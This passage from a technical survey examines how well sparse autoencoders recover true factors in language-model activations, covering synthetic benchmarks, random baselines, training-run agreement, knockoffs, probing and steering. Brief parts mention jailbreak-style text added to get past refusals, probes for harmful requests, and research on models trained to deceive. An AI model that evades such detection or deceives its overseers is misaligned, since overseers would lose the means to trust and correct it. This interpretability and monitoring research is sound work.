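| Test | Factors | Dimensions | Active on average | d / (k ln(m/k)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
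| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, with 100 factors | 100 | 47 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Linear Representation Bench | 1,000 | 768 | 10 | 17 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 3.7 |

#### The Linear Representation Bench

Tang and colleagues tested feature anchoring on a synthetic benchmark called the Linear Representation Bench. It has far more dimensions than inference requires, which may be one reason why TopK recovered 84.9% of the factors there. The scoring is also generous, because it matches each factor to whichever of 16,000 latents has the closest encoder direction and lets several factors share a latent. Recovering 849 of the 1,000 factors does not show whether the other 15,000 or so latents are any good, and in a language model a researcher would not know which latents were the good ones.

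Only ten factors were active per input, but the ReLU SAE, with a recovery rate of 0%, had about 2,800 active latents. A JumpReLU SAE that also recovered nothing had about 1,600, and the TopK SAE had 54. Because L0 (the number of active latents per input) differed so much, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sparsity rule. A stronger penalty might have helped ReLU and JumpReLU.

Tang and colleagues also tested two methods related to the SAE. A transcoder recovered 24% of the factors, and a crosscoder, which learns shared latents for several sets of activations, recovered 56%.

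#### Correlated and nested factors

SynthSAEBench, from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, comes closer to the conditions that cause hedging and absorption. About two-thirds of its factors belong to 128 trees, in which a factor can be active only if its parent is active and its siblings are not. A "dog" factor, for example, would require "animal" and exclude "cat". The factors also have weaker correlations with one another. A few are common and many are rare, with frequencies ranging from 40% of inputs to 0.05%.

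The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are true factors. Training on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU. The benchmark's "MCC" is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms, so its values can't be compared with those of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who compute MCC on codes. Random atoms would score about 0.15.

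Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE at values of L0 from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best atoms and detected active factors best, despite poor reconstruction. Their highest average F1 score was about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most common factors averaged 0.974, so even a linear read-out could recover most of the information the SAEs missed.

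SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder reconstructed activations best but learned poor atoms. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increased the overlap between atoms, these SAEs explained more of the variance but their atoms got worse. Selecting atoms one at a time apparently let the SAEs use accidental overlaps to fit the activation.

The evidence for more elaborate inference is therefore mixed. FISTA outperformed one-pass encoders when it had the true dictionary or a good learned one, but on this benchmark a more flexible encoder helped the SAE fit the data with wrong atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test classical dictionary learning, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues did not use nested factors, so it is still unknown whether classical dictionary learning keeps its advantage when factors depend on each other in realistic ways.

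### How far the results carry over to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a minimum test. The linear representation hypothesis holds exactly in it, and they argue that an SAE that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a language model.

That inference holds only if the synthetic problem is otherwise no harder than the real one. The atoms in SynthSAEBench overlap about as much as a billion random atoms would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. By the same calculation, even trillions of random atoms would overlap less than this in a model with many more dimensions. A real network might also arrange its atoms so that factors that often occur together interfere less, whereas a random dictionary is generated without regard to co-occurrence. Failure on the benchmark is strong evidence of a weakness in the method, but the weakness could matter less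 in some real networks.

The best evidence that the results transfer is that the benchmark reproduces findings from language models. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing but reconstruct poorly, matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on probing, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally. Raising L0 also leads to more of the active factors being found, but also more false alarms. The ranking of Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs changed little when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the trees.

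The scores themselves transfer less well. For example, standard L1 SAEs did poorly in the default setting but had the best atoms of any type when each factor's strength varied widely. Nobody knows how widely strengths vary in a real network, or how strongly its factors depend on each other. None of these benchmarks includes circles or other curved factors, and they may lack other properties of real activations. An MCC of 0.8 on synthetic data is therefore not an estimate of the MCC on a language model.

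Successes on synthetic data also depend on information that researchers lack for a language model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues could give classical dictionary learning exactly as many atoms as there were factors, and could stop adding samples once the MCC approached 1. With a language model, researchers would have to choose the number of atoms without knowing the number of factors, and decide when to stop adding samples without knowing the MCC.

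## Judging recovery in a real network

For a language model, nobody can compute an MCC or compare learned atoms with true ones. Researchers instead check for properties that a correct dictionary should have, such as good reconstruction or latents with a clear meaning. A wrong dictionary may have them too, so a check is more useful the harder it is for a wrong dictionary to pass.

### Reconstruction and loss recovered

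*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while recovering almost none of the factors behind them. Its synthetic test has 3,200 factors with random atoms in 100 dimensions, with 20 factors active on average. Four types of SAE were trained with the right number of latents and the right L0. When all factors were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no factors. BatchTopK, for example, had a close atom (cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200. TopK, the fourth type, recovered 99.9% of them.

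In a more realistic version, the factors' frequencies ranged from 6% of inputs to about 3 in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the factors, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of factors account for about 55% of all activations, so an SAE that finds only those still describes much of what happens on a typical input, but it would be of little use to someone looking for a rare factor.

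The test is hard. By the estimate 2k ln(m/k), L1 minimisation would need about 200 dimensions to recover these codes even with the true dictionary, twice as many as the test provides. *Sanity Checks* argues that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder, but a real network may have more dimensions relative to the number needed. By the same estimate, Gemma 2 2B has just enough dimensions to recover 200 active factors out of 32,768.

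Loss recovered is a somewhat better check, because it ignores errors that don't affect the model's predictions. But it is an average over ordinary text, so it can stay high even when one particular factor is lost. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this kind of missing information with linear probes for harmful requests. Training the probe on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations lowered its AUC by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts, but by 0.048 on new kinds. A good score on either measure shows that the latents together preserve most of the information, but it is weak evidence about any single atom.

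### Automatic explanations

A high score on an automated interpretability test shows that a short description predicts when a latent is active, but not that the network uses the pattern described. In 2025, Heap and colleagues obtained plausible explanations even from SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text.

A description can also be wrong or too broad. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent whose automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", although it identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.99. Another latent, which supposedly detected mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

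Averaging explanation scores over latents can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which a small share of the latents reconstructs the whole activation in an incomprehensible way, while each of the others detects one specific pair of words. Nearly every latent would have an excellent explanation, but those explanations would cover almost none of the reconstruction. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active, and reporting the weighted average alongside the plain one.

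### Comparison with random baselines

It is easier to interpret a score when one knows what an SAE can achieve without learning the factors. *Sanity Checks* therefore compares normal SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms keep random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each atom can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
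- **Frozen encoder:** each latent responds to a random direction, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
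| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

For example, the editing test replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then say that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others unchanged. Explanations of latents also scored almost as well for the soft-frozen SAE (0.88) as for the trained SAE (0.90).

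Across three layers of two models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 of probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 of editing. *Sanity Checks* concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs, which is too strong because the paper takes the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them.

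Probing and explanation scores depend on when a latent is active, which an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn. A frozen encoder is therefore the better control for both measures, and it did clearly worse. Its probing score was 0.64 against 0.72, and only about 30% of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder can learn atoms that are far from random. For example, an atom made of 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a true atom orthogonal to that direction satisfies the constraint. Its cosine similarity with the true atom is 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions. Good scores for this baseline may therefore mean that partly correct atoms are enough for these tests.

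The editing score was little use for distinguishing trained SAEs from frozen ones on a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B, where every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit with no effect would score 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the fact and 1 for preserving the others.

The baselines are still worth training. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any topic by chance, so a probing score of 0.7 means little by itself. The difference between that score and the score of a frozen-encoder baseline with the same data, size and L0 is much more informative.

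### Agreement between training runs

If only one sparse dictionary fits the activations, SAEs with different random starts should all find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two 32,768-latent SAEs on Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

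Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these latents had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with an explanation score of 0.87, but the latent matched to it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable patterns that other runs find.

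Longer training increased agreement between runs, while more latents and a higher k reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, but higher agreement doesn't make them more correct. When absorption gives a merged "animal and dog" atom a lower loss than the true dog atom, every run tends to learn the merged one.

Agreement between runs also means little if they share a random initialization. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all SAEs in Gemma Scope were initialized with the same seed. In *Sanity Checks*, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, close to its final 86%, though most of its atoms had barely turned from their starting directions.

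#### Unstable latents in stable regions

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as matched in another run if that run had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, but these SAEs were smaller and the criterion ignored the encoder. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

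The latents that reappeared (the stable ones) mattered more to the model's predictions. Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction barely changed those predictions, even though the researchers removed four times as many of them to make up for their lower frequency. Descriptions of unstable latents often concerned spelling, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

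The individual unstable atoms changed from run to run, but together they covered a similar region of the activation space each time. Earlier work had found the same for high-frequency latents. An unstable latent may therefore be one of many descriptions of something real, such as a curved shape. However, the region took up about 60% of the dimensions, so its stability narrows down the factors very little.

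#### Identifiable SAEs

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) study when separate runs are guaranteed to agree in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, independent runs give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

Agreement on the dictionary doesn't establish recovery, because two SAEs can share a dictionary and still identify different factors as active. This could happen with the three-atom dictionary from the beginning, where some activations fit more than one code with two active factors. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

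They also prove that the dictionaries and codes of two SAEs nearly agree under these conditions:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation well.
- The atoms that are active on any two inputs, taken together, satisfy the restricted isometry property. Unlike the full property, one can estimate this from data, because it covers only combinations that occur.
- The latents occur in varied combinations and at varied strengths.

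The last condition requires that, for every latent, some pairs of inputs share that latent and no other. The true dictionary fails this condition when factors are nested, since two texts about dogs always share "animal" as well as "dog". After absorption the condition can hold, because the animal latent is off on dog texts. The theorem may therefore guarantee agreement on a wrong dictionary but not on the true one.

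Nelson and colleagues propose two repaired models. The first, iSAE, uses the signed codes of AbsTopK and penalizes the squared overlaps between atoms that have large readings on the same input. The second, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-pass encoder with five LISTA-style rounds. In the table, code agreement is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

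| SAE | Error, synthetic | Code agreement, synthetic | Error, Pythia-160M | Code agreement, Pythia-160M | Code agreement, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

On synthetic data with random atoms, iSAE-ME worked almost perfectly. TopK was at a disadvantage because the true strengths could be positive or negative, so it needed two latents for every factor.

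Results on real activations were quite different. On Pythia, iSAE-ME had the lowest error but also the least agreement. Without the new penalty, the iSAE had more agreement than TopK but less than AbsTopK, and its error was slightly higher than TopK's. No version improved on TopK in both error and agreement. The penalty did raise agreement, from 0.40 to 0.47, when the researchers computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit. They suspect that optimisation is the main obstacle for iSAE-ME. Another possibility is that real activations, unlike the synthetic ones, are not sums of single-direction factors, in which case a flexible encoder would have many equally good solutions.

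### Knockoffs against false discoveries

Someone who searches thousands of latents for one related to positive film reviews will find some that correlate with the label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a method from statistics:

1. Generate an artificial copy of each latent. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but add no information about the label.
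2. Train a classifier on the originals and the copies together, and subtract the size of each copy's weight from that of its original.
3. A latent without relevant information is equally likely to come out ahead of its copy or behind it. The number of latents that lose by a given margin therefore estimates how many win by that margin through luck.
4. Choose the margin so that lucky winners make up an estimated 10% of the selected latents at most.

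Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active of 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method selected 129 latents. On average, no more than about 13 of these should be false discoveries.

This guarantee assumes that the copies match the latents' distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE codes are never negative and are often exactly zero. The conclusion that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious also doesn't follow, because knockoffs limit false discoveries but not missed ones, and a latent unrelated to sentiment may well represent something else.

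A latent that passes probably carries information about the label that the other tested latents lack. But it may not match a factor, and the network may not use it. Even latents with random encoder directions could pass if those directions happen to contain information about sentiment.

### Usefulness on tasks

If latents match the factors behind a label, a classifier that uses only a few of them should need less data and be misled less easily by accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They took Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, selected up to 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them.

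The comparison included five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations. For each task, the researchers picked the classifier with the best validation score, once with SAE classifiers among the candidates and once without. SAEs therefore got credit only on tasks where a practitioner would have chosen them based on validation scores.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. Including them gave no average benefit when there were very few examples or the classes were unbalanced. When many labels were wrong, SAE classifiers did no better than logistic regression. On eight tasks whose test data differed from the training data, they often did worse.

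An earlier Anthropic study took each latent's maximum over all tokens in a text and found a slight advantage for SAEs. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAEs beat the baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from several tokens.

#### DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues compared ways to detect harmful requests, including those with added text meant to get past a model's refusals. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with new kinds of added text. A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC above 0.999 on the new prompts. Single SAE latents did much worse. About 20 latents together could fit the training prompts but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

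Because of this and similar results elsewhere, the team announced in 2025 that it would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. It turned to topics including comparing models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. The researchers no longer expected a breakthrough from SAEs and thought the field had probably invested too much in them, though they did not call them useless.

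These studies don't measure recovery directly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few factors, in which case even a perfect dictionary would fail. A probe that is already nearly perfect leaves little room for improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the true factors might offer only a mild advantage. But in the synthetic tests of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, accurate codes did help on new combinations of factors, so the lack of a consistent benefit across more than a hundred tasks is some evidence against current dictionaries. It doesn't show whether the problem lies in the atoms, the encoder or the assumptions.

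### Effects of interventions

In an intervention, a researcher changes a latent's strength and sees how the model's output changes. This is the only one of these checks that tests whether a direction matters to the network's behavior. Kantamneni and colleagues cite two encouraging results. In one study, SAE latents helped to find and remove a bias from a classifier. In another, switching off latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text).

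*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that selected latents can make Qwen3 models refuse requests. A response counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". A model that could only write such phrases would also score perfectly, so the result is convincing only if the model's other abilities remain intact.

A wrong atom can pass this kind of test. Strengthening the merged "animal and dog" atom would probably make a model write about dogs, because the atom contains the dog direction. A true factor could also fail if later layers don't use it on the chosen task. Even a strong effect doesn't show that an SAE was needed to find the direction. In a 2025 steering benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

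### Where a partial dictionary helps

Exploring data requires much less from a dictionary than explaining a network does. DeepMind's team noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless prompts turned out to contain questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation latent that distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

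A third latent revealed labeling errors in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, but many of the sentences that activated it were labeled "grammatical". The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression on the activations.

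In all these cases, the researchers could check the suggestion without trusting the latent, for example by counting final characters. A misleading latent would have wasted a little of their time. They later found that logistic regression could also have revealed the punctuation and grammar problems, so the SAE was convenient but not essential. Smith and colleagues think SAEs are also promising for auditing models, investigating puzzling failures and suggesting hypotheses about labelled texts.

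Since the 2024 dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers have released public collections of SAEs such as Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope. In 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features*, from Alibaba, trained SAEs on three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. It evaluated them by explained variance, loss recovered and the refusal experiment. These results support using the SAEs as research tools but don't establish whether they recover the models' underlying factors. On attention outputs, the SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less reliably than those with 16,000.

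A partial dictionary cannot show that a factor is absent. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that a full list of a model's features might let researchers verify that it will never lie. But a third of the latents appeared in only one of nine runs, so the lack of a "deception" latent in one SAE is very weak evidence that the model has no such factor.

### A checklist for trusting a latent

1. **State the claim.** "This latent often responds to legal text" needs far less evidence than "the network has a factor for legal text" or "the network uses it to answer this question".
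2. **Look beyond the strongest examples.** Read texts that activate the latent weakly, and search for cases it should detect but misses. Include other languages, unusual wording and specific subtypes that may have their own latents.
3. **Account for the search.** If you picked the latent from thousands, test it on fresh data. Knockoffs can help with a long list of candidates.
4. **Compare it with simple alternatives.** Train a linear probe for the same property, and look for the best latent in an SAE with a frozen encoder. If either does equally well, good performance says little about this latent.
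5. **Train more SAEs.** Use at least five other random starts, and vary the width and L0. A latent that reappears in only half of all runs would appear in all five just 3% of the time. If it doesn't reappear, check whether a group of latents covers the same region.
6. **Intervene.** Switch the latent off and strengthen it, then compare the effects with equally large changes along a random direction and the probe's direction. Measure unrelated abilities too.
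7. **Confirm the conclusion without the SAE.** Count something in the data, edit the input or run a new behavioural test.

Steps 1, 2 and 7 are usually enough for exploring data. A claim about how the network works requires all seven, but even a latent that passes them all could be a stable mixture of factors that nearly always occur together.
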